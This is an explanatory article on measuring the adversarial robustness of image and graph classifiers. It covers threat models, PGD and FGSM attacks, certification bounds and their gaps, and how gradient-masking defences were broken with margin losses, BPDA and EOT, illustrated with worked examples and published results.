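# Evaluating adversarial robustness with projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, for image and graph models

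## What robust accuracy measures and what an attack can prove

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate network mistake one object for another. Researchers usually estimate robustness by searching for harmful changes to a set of test images and counting the predictions that stay correct. The two most widely used methods are projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the model's gradients to search for a change that causes an error, and AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Researchers have since adapted such attacks to graph neural networks, which classify items by combining information along the links between them. For both images and graphs,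 if a prediction stays correct under attack, either the model is robust at that input or the attack was too weak.

### Logits and the margin

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and returns one score per class. These scores are the logits, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest one. The margin compares the true class y with its closest rival:

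m(x) = (logit of y) − (highest logit of any other class)

If a picture of a cat gets a score of 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and less for everything else, its margin is 4.1 − 3.2 = 0.9. The prediction is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative. An adversarial example is an input that has been altered within an agreed limit and whose margin has become negative.

Robustness depends on how far the input has to move before the margin reaches zero. The size of the margin is little evidence of robustness by itself, because multiplying every logit by ten makes the margin ten times larger without changing any prediction.

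### The threat model

The threat model specifies how far an attacker may change the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The paper insists on one because a claim of robustness is otherwise untestable or trivially false. It is trivially false if the attacker has no limits, for example, because they could replace an image of a cat with an image of a dog.

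The goal is usually any misclassification at all, though a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class. The capability is a set of allowed inputs. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as

{ z in D : d(x, z) ≤ ε }

where D holds all valid images (every pixel value between 0 and 1), d is a distance and ε, epsilon, is the budget. Two distances account for most of the literature. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may alter every value in the image, each by at most ε. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of squares.

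For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the customary L-infinity budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this lets every value move by eight steps, about 3% of the range. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use that figure for their public leaderboard, along with an L2 budget of 0.5. Neither set contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, far over 0.5. The L2 attacker, on the other hand, may spend the entire 0.5 on a single value. (For a graph, the budget is normally a number of edges to add or remove.)

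Such small budgets are used because the true label should stay the same throughout the allowed set. Carlini and colleagues concede that these budgets represent real attackers poorly. They defend the set-up by arguing that a model that is not robust to these small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic threats too, although robustness to the small changes does not imply robustness to those threats.

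### A worst case, and who has to prove what

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs whose margin stays positive at every point of the allowed set. An image that the model misclassifies unaltered counts as a failure, so robust accuracy at ε = 0 equals ordinary accuracy.

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because an input counts as correct only if the model is right on every allowed perturbation of it. A few thousand samples estimate ordinary accuracy well because it is an average, but sampling is of little use for finding a worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas an adversary deliberately searches for it.

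A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on one input. Anyone can check that the altered image lies within the budget and run it through the network once to see the wrong label, so it doesn't matter how the attacker found it. A failed attack shows only that one search, with one group of settings, found no error among the points it visited in the allowed set. For a CIFAR-10 image, that set is roughly a cube in 3,072 dimensions, with 2^3072 corners.

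The share of inputs that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. It can equal the true figure or exceed it, and a better attack can only bring it down. A lower bound needs a certificate, meaning a calculation which shows that the margin stays positive over the whole allowed set at once:

certified share ≤ robust accuracy ≤ share surviving attack

A failed certification is as ambiguous as a failed attack. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certification methods, notes that either the input is not robust or the method is too loose to prove that it is.

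The annual contest for programs that verify neural networks builds this asymmetry into its rules. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. Earlier contests allowed small rounding errors in the constraints, which slightly enlarged the set of allowed inputs. In principle, one tool could therefore prove a network safe while another found a counterexample just outside the original limits. Since 2026, the altered input must obey the limits exactly. Rounding can still decide cases almost on the boundary between two classes, because computers evaluate networks with finite precision.

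### Both bounds on a linear margin

Take a classifier with two input values, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the margin

m = 2a − b − 0.3

At the point (0.5, 0.5) the margin is 0.2, so the prediction is correct. An L-infinity budget of ε lets the attacker change each value by up to ε. The strongest attack lowers a by ε, which reduces the margin by 2ε, and raises b by ε, which reduces it by another ε. The lowest reachable margin is therefore 0.2 − 3ε.

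With ε = 0.05, the lowest margin is 0.05. Because this is positive, the point is provably robust, and no future attack at this ε can succeed. With ε = 0.10, the lowest margin is −0.10, which the attacker reaches at (0.4, 0.6). This one input is enough to prove that the point is not robust. The lowest margin reaches zero at ε = 0.2/3, or about 0.067.

If an attacker changes only b in the ε = 0.10 case, raising it to 0.6 lowers the margin to 0.10 but doesn't change the label, so the attacker wrongly counts the point as robust. Random guessing is not much better. About one sixteenth of the allowed square has a negative margin, so ten random tries all miss that region slightly more than half the time.

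Certificates can err in the opposite direction, by failing to certify a point that is robust. Interval bound propagation, one of the least compute-intensive methods, calculates a lower and an upper bound on the value of every unit in the network, layer by layer. Suppose a two-layer network computes the same margin as m = 0.5u + 1.5v − 0.3, where u = a + b and v = a − b. With ε = 0.06, u lies between 0.88 and 1.12 and v between −0.12 and 0.12. Combining the two lowest values gives 0.44 − 0.18 − 0.3 = −0.04, so the method certifies nothing. Yet the true minimum is 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.02, and the point is robust. The bound is too low because u is lowest when a and b are both low, while v is lowest when a is low and b is high. These cannot happen together, but the separate intervals for u and v don't capture that constraint.

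The calculation for the linear case, margin divided by the fastest rate at which it can fall, also applies to deep networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for L2 distance. If the logit vector can never change more than L times as fast as the input, then no input change shorter than m/(√2·L), where m is the margin, can alter the prediction. Multiplying together the maximum rates of the individual layers gives a valid L, but typically one so large that the guaranteed distance is close to zero. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being certifiable are logically independent. A linear classifier is always certifiable, even when its margins are too small to be useful, and a network may be hard to fool without anyone having a way to prove it.

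### How wide the gap is on real networks

For small networks, we can compute the exact robust accuracy and see how far off each bound was. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) did this for classifiers of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The table below gives results for one small convolutional design, trained separately for each L-infinity budget. Its accuracies are 100% minus the paper's reported error rates.

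| Budget ε | Survives PGD (upper bound) | Exact robust accuracy | Earlier certificate (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At the smallest budget PGD is nearly exact. At the largest it overstates robustness by almost ten percentage points, because it missed an existing adversarial example for about a tenth of the test images. Tjeng and colleagues found that such misses were far more likely when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the budget. The older certificate was further from the true robust accuracy than PGD in every row. This is consistent with Croce and colleagues' reason for listing only attack results on their leaderboard, which is that the upper bounds from attacks are typically much tighter than the lower bounds from certificates.

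The gap also depends heavily on how the network was trained. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both bounds for two networks of the same seven-layer design on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained the first on adversarial examples. It kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a leading verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so they put its certified accuracy at about zero. They trained the second partly on interval bounds to make it easy to certify. Its accuracy was 36.69% under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified, so its robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point, but its ordinary accuracy was only 53.69%, against 73.55% for the first. The first network may well be more robust, as the attack results suggest, but its robust accuracy has only been shown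 to lie somewhere between about zero and 42%.

### Why nobody just computes the exact figure

Most of the networks in this literature use ReLU units, which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is linear, and finding the lowest margin is a routine problem, a bigger version of the example with a and b. But n units have up to 2^n on-off patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units, which allow about 10^90 patterns. Their verifier avoids most of the splitting into on and off cases, but it can still take several hours on one input to a network of that size, according to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019).

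No clever algorithm is likely to remove the difficulty altogether. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some allowed input drives a ReLU network to a given kind of output is NP-complete, so a fast general method would also solve a huge family of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is a list of clauses, each demanding that at least one of three true-or-false statements hold. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and a single ReLU unit can check a clause:

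y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This output equals 1 if any of the three statements is true and 0 if none is. The outputs for all the clauses add up to the number of clauses only if the input solves the puzzle. Anyone who could quickly tell whether such an input exists could quickly solve 3-SAT.

Later work ruled out some ways around this difficulty. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that confirming that no bad input exists, the complement of deciding whether one does, is co-NP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that a version of the problem with some tolerance built in remains NP-hard even for ReLU networks only four units wide.

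These results describe the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues verified one with over 100,000 ReLU units, mainly because most units never switch between on and off within a small perturbation budget. In a network trained for certification, on average only 121 of 4,804 units could not be shown to stay on or off, and verifying an image took 3.5 seconds. In a network with the same design trained against PGD, 546 units could not be, and verifying an image took 136 seconds. So the training that produces the best results under attack also tends to produce the networks that are hardest to verify.

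There has been progress since then, but a gap remains between what attacks can break and what verifiers can certify. The tests that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026 include two CIFAR-10 image transformers, which their designers deliberately made shallow and narrow. The perturbation budget is 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. The designers removed the images that PGD could break in 1,000 restarts and those that a simple bound could already certify, leaving only the images that neither method had settled. For large networks at the usual budget, the attack figure is usually the only informative one.

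### What the attacker knows

The remaining part of the threat model is what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses everything about the model, including its weights and gradients. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs for the inputs the attacker submits, either the scores or just the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered input on one model and tries it on another. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence it targets.

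An adversarial example is valid whatever the attacker knew, but the attacker's knowledge matters a great deal when interpreting a failed attack. Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluators should assume full knowledge of the defence, following the principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. They consider standard attacks with default settings insufficient, because researchers tuned those attacks against earlier defences and a new defence may defeat them for incidental reasons. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) make the same case for graphs in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, arguing that surviving a non-adaptive attack shows only that a defence suppresses a narrow subset of the possible changes. They acknowledge that such attacks matter for security in practice, since a real adversary is unlikely to know everything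 about the model and its data.

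## From one gradient step to projected gradient descent, 2013 to 2018

An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate how its output responds to a small change in any input value. This calculation uses backpropagation, as training does, but for the input pixels instead of the weights. Between 2013 and 2018, researchers developed it into an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which is still the usual first test of robustness.

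### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They set no budget. Instead they looked for the shortest change r, in L2 length, that gives an image x a chosen wrong label while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Finding the true shortest change is hard, so they minimised

c·|r| + loss(x + r, wrong label)

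with a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS, and searched for a value of c that produced the wrong label with a small change.

This worked on every sample the team tried, for every network they studied. Changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 always fooled two networks that classify digits. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that the team had trained separately, which makes transfer attacks possible. But the optimiser was too slow to use routinely during training.

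### One step along the sign of the gradient

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the optimiser with a single gradient calculation. The attack uses the gradient of a surrogate loss, a smooth function that tends to rise as the prediction gets worse. It can't use the number of errors, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the predicted label unchanged. The usual surrogate is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true class.

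Let g be the gradient of this loss with respect to the input. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under an L-infinity budget each δᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε, independently of the others. The sum is largest if δᵢ is ε wherever gᵢ is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ. That sum has one term per input value, so the rise can be large even when ε is tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist mainly for this reason, because networks behave almost linearly, and in a linear model thousands of invisible changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the test digits.

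For a two-class linear model, FGSM finds the worst allowed perturbation exactly. In the earlier example, where the margin is 2a − b − 0.3, one step of 0.10 moves the input from (0.5, 0.5) to the worst corner, (0.4, 0.6).

A bend in the function is enough to break this. Suppose an attacker can change a single input by t, with ε = 0.10, and the margin is

m(t) = 4·|t − 0.07| − 0.05

The unaltered input has a margin of 0.23, and the margin initially falls as t increases. FGSM moves in one step to t = 0.10, where the margin is 0.07 and the prediction is still correct. This step goes past the adversarial examples, which lie between t = 0.0575 and t = 0.0825.

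### Repeating the step

The obvious fix is to take smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) did this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* and called it the "basic iterative method". They moved each pixel value by one level out of 255 per step, then clipped the image back into the budget. Their rule of thumb for the number of steps gives 10 for a budget of 8 levels and 20 for a budget of 16. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, FGSM roughly halved a standard network's accuracy at the smallest budget, but larger budgets hardly lowered it further until ε passed 32 levels. The iterative method caused more errors with finer changes, at least for budgets below 48 levels.

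Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised this procedure as projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints. (It is descent on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up.) The update is

x_next = P( x_now + α · sign(g) )

where g is the gradient at the current point, α is the step size and P is the projection, which returns the nearest point in the allowed set. For an L-infinity budget, P clips each value to within ε of the original and then to the range from 0 to 1.

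An L2 budget changes both parts. The steepest direction is now the gradient itself, so the step is α·g/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's L2 length. If the total change is then longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε and keeps its direction:

P(z) = x + ε · (z − x)/‖z − x‖

Clipping the pixels to the valid range afterwards never moves the point farther from the original image, so the result stays within the budget.

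The linear example illustrates the L-infinity version with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04. The attack uses the negative margin as its loss, so every step lowers a and raises b.

| Step | Point before projection | Point after projection | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.20 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.54) | (0.46, 0.54) | 0.08 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.58) | (0.42, 0.58) | −0.04 |
| 3 | (0.38, 0.62) | (0.40, 0.60) | −0.10 |

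The second step changes the label. The third would leave the allowed square, so the projection clips the input to the corner, and further steps stay there. With an L2 budget of 0.10, the same three steps end at a margin of about −0.02, because the attacker can no longer change both values by the full 0.10.

Mądry and colleagues also started each run at a random point inside the budget instead of at the original image. An evaluator can then run PGD several times on the same image and count the prediction as robust only if no run changes it.

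### Training against the attack

Adversarial training uses attacked images as training data. Goodfellow and colleagues did it with FGSM and cut a network's error under that same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the network's weights. The inner maximization finds the allowed change to an image that raises the loss most, with the weights held fixed. An evaluator attacking a finished network faces the same problem, so PGD can be used for both training and evaluation. The outer minimization is ordinary training, except that each update first runs PGD on a batch of images and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

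Changing the weights also changes the worst case, so this adjustment might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem justifies it when a single δ attains the maximum, because the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights then equals the gradient at that δ held fixed. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. ReLU networks attacked with PGD satisfy neither condition, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

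Training with PGD takes a lot of computation because every attack step needs its own round of backpropagation. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which first scaled this training to ImageNet, used 53 machines with one graphics processor each.

Training on weak attacks takes less computation, but it can lower the loss without making the network robust. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet network on one-step attacks. At a perturbation budget of 16 pixel levels, its accuracy was 73.9% under the one-step attack and 1.5% under the iterated version. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where a network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM scored 90.3% on unaltered images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under seven steps of PGD.

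Higher accuracy under attack than without it is suspicious. Kurakin and colleagues traced this effect to FGSM's use of the true label, which produces a change so simple and predictable that a network can learn to recognise it and infer the label. They called this "label leaking" and advised against using FGSM to evaluate robustness.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found a second mechanism. One-step training had made the loss curve so sharply around each image that the gradient at the image no longer predicted the loss further away. This was an early case of gradient masking. The similarity between one-step and multi-step changes to an image, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, fell from 0.13 in an ordinary network to 0.02 in one trained with one-step attacks. Random starts later made one-step training competitive with PGD training, according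 to *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020), though it still often produced networks that only masked their gradients.

### What 100,000 random starts showed

PGD climbs to a local maximum of the loss, but a much higher one could exist elsewhere in the perturbation budget. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, on ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

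The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and their changes to the image were nearly at right angles to each other. But for any one image and network, the final losses were almost the same, with no extreme outliers.

From this they conjectured that a network that resists PGD should resist all first-order attacks, meaning those that use only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input. If 100,000 runs of PGD all reach about the same loss, another gradient method is unlikely to reach a much higher one. They compared this to cryptography, where a system only has to be secure against adversaries with realistic computing power. Since nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning is first-order, they considered the restriction to first-order attacks realistic. They granted that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, but argued that first-order methods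 would struggle to find them.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports accuracy figures that give some reason for caution, because accuracy fell when PGD used more starts or more steps. The adversarially trained MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy under 40 steps from one start, 90.4% under 40 steps from 20 starts, and 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starts. Runs from different starts can reach similar losses and still end on opposite sides of the boundary between two classes. On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network kept 50.0% under the seven-step attack used to train it and 45.8% under 20 steps.

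Whether the conjecture holds also depends on the network. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 10,000 starts on a network trained with one of the low-compute defences from *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. For some images, very few starts led to a high loss. The narrow spread of losses that Mądry and colleagues saw was a property of the networks they tested, so an evaluator can't assume it for a new defence.

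### Choices left to the user

Running PGD requires choosing a step size, a loss, and the number of iterations and restarts. A bad choice can only make the model look more robust than it is.

No input value can move further than kα in k steps of size α. In the linear example, five steps of 0.01 end at (0.45, 0.55), where the margin is still 0.05. Tramèr and colleagues therefore set α to at least ε/k. Even that can be too small with a random start, because a value that begins at one edge of the budget may need to move 2ε to reach the other. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01, which move a value by at most 0.4, while the full width of the budget is 0.6. This may be partly why 100 steps did better.

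Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found the same problem in a network that detects intrusions. They averaged its accuracy over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.30. The average was 71.3% under FGSM and 76.1% under ten steps of PGD with a step size of 0.01, so PGD was weaker even though it is supposedly the stronger attack. Its ten steps could cover a total distance of at most 0.10, so they could not reach the edge of any larger budget. Raising the step size to 0.10 lowered the average accuracy to 67.4%.

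Steps can also be too large. In the example with the bend, PGD with a step of 0.05 moves from t = 0 to 0.05, then alternates between 0.10 and 0.05. The margins at those two points are 0.07 and 0.03, so no number of iterations would find an adversarial example. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, includes a real case in which attacks were computed on some detectors and transferred to others. With ten steps and a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, a step of 0.01 cut the detectors' ranking score by 64.8%, while a step of 0.05 cut it by only 40.1%.

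With a step of 0.04 in the same example, the attack alternates between t = 0.04, where the prediction is correct, and t = 0.08, where it is wrong. If an evaluator checks only the last point, the result depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of PGD that avoids this by keeping the best point of the whole run.

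Restarts can make up for a poor step size. With a step of 0.05, half of all random starts in the bent example lead to an adversarial example, so five starts all fail only about 3% of the time. Attacks on real defences can need far more restarts. Mosbach and colleagues attacked MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, first with the usual settings and then with larger steps, more iterations and finally 10,000 restarts. The two defences in the table, logit squeezing and clean logit pairing, penalise a network's logits during training and add little computation.

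| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 200 steps of about 0.2, one start | 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| PGD adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first column would have supported a claim that logit squeezing gives substantial robustness, and almost none of it was real. The adversarially trained network lost only about seven points. The best step here was about two thirds of the budget, a proportion that would have been far too large in the *RAID* test, so no fixed step suits every model. (Croce and Hein's later version of PGD sets its own.)

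Restarts matter less for networks without such distorted losses, particularly if the aim is only to compare models. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that repeated random starts raise attack success by 10% or more. But in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three starts raised the success rate against image transformers without changing which kind of transformer was more vulnerable. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranks 20 models nearly the same with one start as with five, though its main evaluation still tries two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, with five starts each. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses 20 steps of ε/4 and three starts, which is typical of current practice.

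PGD can fail because of its loss even when its other settings are sound. As the probability of the true class approaches 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero, and Croce and Hein point out that a computer may round it to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD doesn't move the input and the prediction doesn't change. An attacker can instead use the negative margin, which doesn't flatten out in this way. Mądry and colleagues tried a loss of this type on their CIFAR-10 network, and the attack was slightly weaker, leaving accuracy at 46.8% after 30 steps compared with 45.8% after 20 steps on cross-entropy.

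## Defences that hid gradients and the attacks that answered them, 2017 to 2020

PGD only works if the gradient points towards errors. A defence can spoil the gradient without removing any adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and it makes the network look robust when it isn't. Between 2017 and 2020, three studies re-tested 32 published defences and broke nearly all of them. Most of the successful attacks needed only a better loss or a better estimate of the gradient.

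### The Carlini-Wagner margin loss

Defensive distillation was an early defence that hid gradients. It trains one network with its logits divided by a constant, then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities. This pushes the logits so far apart that the predicted class gets a probability of almost exactly 1, where cross-entropy is flat and gives an attack almost no gradient to follow. Distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) succeeded 100% of the time.

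Their attack looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong class t. It minimises

|δ|² + c·f(x + δ), where f = max( highest logit of any class except t − logit of t, −κ )

With κ = 0, f stops falling once the score of class t equals the highest score among the other classes, and the attack then mainly shrinks δ. With a larger κ, the attack continues until t leads by κ, producing high-confidence examples that transfer better to other networks. Similarly, an untargeted attack minimises the margin down to a floor of −κ.

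Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST with random target classes. The loss above succeeded on every image, but on only 44% when probabilities replaced the logits. Cross-entropy also succeeded on every image, but its changes were about 25% larger. Along a straight line from an image to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, while its probability stays near zero and then rises sharply. The gradient of cross-entropy was about 2^−20 at the image and 2^−1 at the adversarial example, roughly 500,000 times larger, so no single value of c suits the whole search.

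*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports a similar effect. When its loss did not use logits, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on only 88.62% of images against an ordinary network, and every image it missed had a cross-entropy of zero.

### Ten detectors

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. An attacker who knows about a detector has to fool it and the classifier at once, so the difficulty is writing one loss that covers both.

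One detector was a second network, D, whose output is positive for suspicious images. Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into a single classifier with an extra class, "adversarial", and gave that class a logit of (D + 1) times the highest ordinary logit, so it has the highest logit when D is positive. An attack that makes the merged classifier choose an ordinary wrong class therefore evades the detector. The attack always succeeded on MNIST, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

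The hardest detector to beat ran the network 30 times with different units randomly switched off, and rejected an image if the predictions varied too much. It caught 95% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10. The merged classifier failed against this detector because the measure of variation uses probabilities, and its gradient varies wildly in size. So Carlini and Wagner fixed several random choices of units and added up the margin losses of the resulting networks. An image that fools all of these networks gets a steady wrong answer, which the detector accepts. The attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger, but they were still invisible. Of the ten detectors, this was the only one Carlini and Wagner didn't consider completely broken.

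### Non-differentiable parts and BPDA

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018 that were said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The masking came from non-differentiable parts, randomness, or gradients that vanished or exploded in very deep computations. The other two defences, whose claims held up, both used adversarial training.

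Suppose a defence includes a non-differentiable step that rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, and a one-pixel image has a margin of 0.45 minus the rounded value. A pixel of 0.42 rounds to 0.4, so the margin is 0.05 and the prediction is correct. Raising the pixel to 0.46 would round it to 0.5 and cause an error, but PGD never moves the pixel because the derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at its jumps.

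Athalye and colleagues' remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA):

1. Run the image through the whole defence, including the rounding, and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss as far as the output of the rounding.
3. In place of the derivative of the rounding, use the derivative of a smooth function with similar values. Here the function that returns its input unchanged will do, and its derivative is 1.
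4. Take a PGD step with the resulting gradient, and repeat.

With steps of 0.02, the pixel moves to 0.44, where the output is unchanged, and then to 0.46, where the prediction is wrong. Because the gradient is only approximate, BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. The attack must also use the smooth function only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack became far weaker against one defence and useless against another.

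One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) for the encoding combined with adversarial training. BPDA, which replaced each digit's jump with a ramp when computing gradients, cut this to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave 47% accuracy, so the encoding had made the network less robust. The designers had trained the network against a weak attack, and it learned to resist only that attack.

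### Randomness and EOT

If a defence changes the image or the network at random each time, a gradient from one run describes only that run. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced to make adversarial examples that survive changes of angle and viewpoint. At every step, the attacker makes n fresh random draws r₁ to rₙ, computes a gradient g for each, and moves along the average:

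[ g(x, r₁) + g(x, r₂) + … + g(x, rₙ) ] / n

Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +1 in 60% of runs and −1 in the other 40%. A single run gives the wrong direction 40% of the time, but the average over 101 runs is wrong only about 2% of the time.

One of the nine defences resized each ImageNet photograph to a random size and padded it at a random position. Its designers tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of these patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and said that attacking a larger set was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to the fixed set. They used expectation over transformation (EOT), which draws new patterns at every step, and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

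### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Backpropagation multiplies together roughly one factor per layer. Over 1,000 layers, the gradient shrinks to about 10^−46 of its original size if each factor is 0.9, and grows by about 10^41 if each factor is 1.1. Defences that clean an image through a long series of calculations before classifying it behave like very deep networks, so their gradients vanish or explode in the same way.

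PixelDefend used a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and considered an attack on the whole system impractical. But the cleaned image is close to the original, so BPDA can treat the cleaning as if it did nothing. This attack reduced accuracy to 9%.

The attacker can also avoid the cleaning loop by reparameterization. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the cleaning leaves unchanged, and then searches over z using gradients that pass only through h and the classifier.

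Defense-GAN replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. These would have defeated a perfect version of the defence, which would have left them unaltered, but the real version searched imperfectly and often changed them. BPDA succeeded on 45% of images, so this was the one defence that they broke only partly.

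### Warning signs of a failed attack

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues collected this experience in a checklist. Several of the checks compare two attacks, one of which can do everything the other can. If the more capable attack finds fewer errors, something is wrong with it.

| Warning sign | Why it reveals a failed attack |
|---|---|
| One gradient step finds more errors than many steps | An iterative attack could take the same step and then improve on it |
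| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so the gradients are probably misleading |
| Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed | A guided search should do better than blind guessing |
| A larger budget doesn't produce more errors | The larger allowed set contains the smaller one |
| Some predictions survive an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
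| Doubling the number of steps produces more errors | The search had not finished |

Thermometer encoding showed one of these signs in its designers' own results. Their white-box attack left its accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples transferred from another network cut it to 67%.

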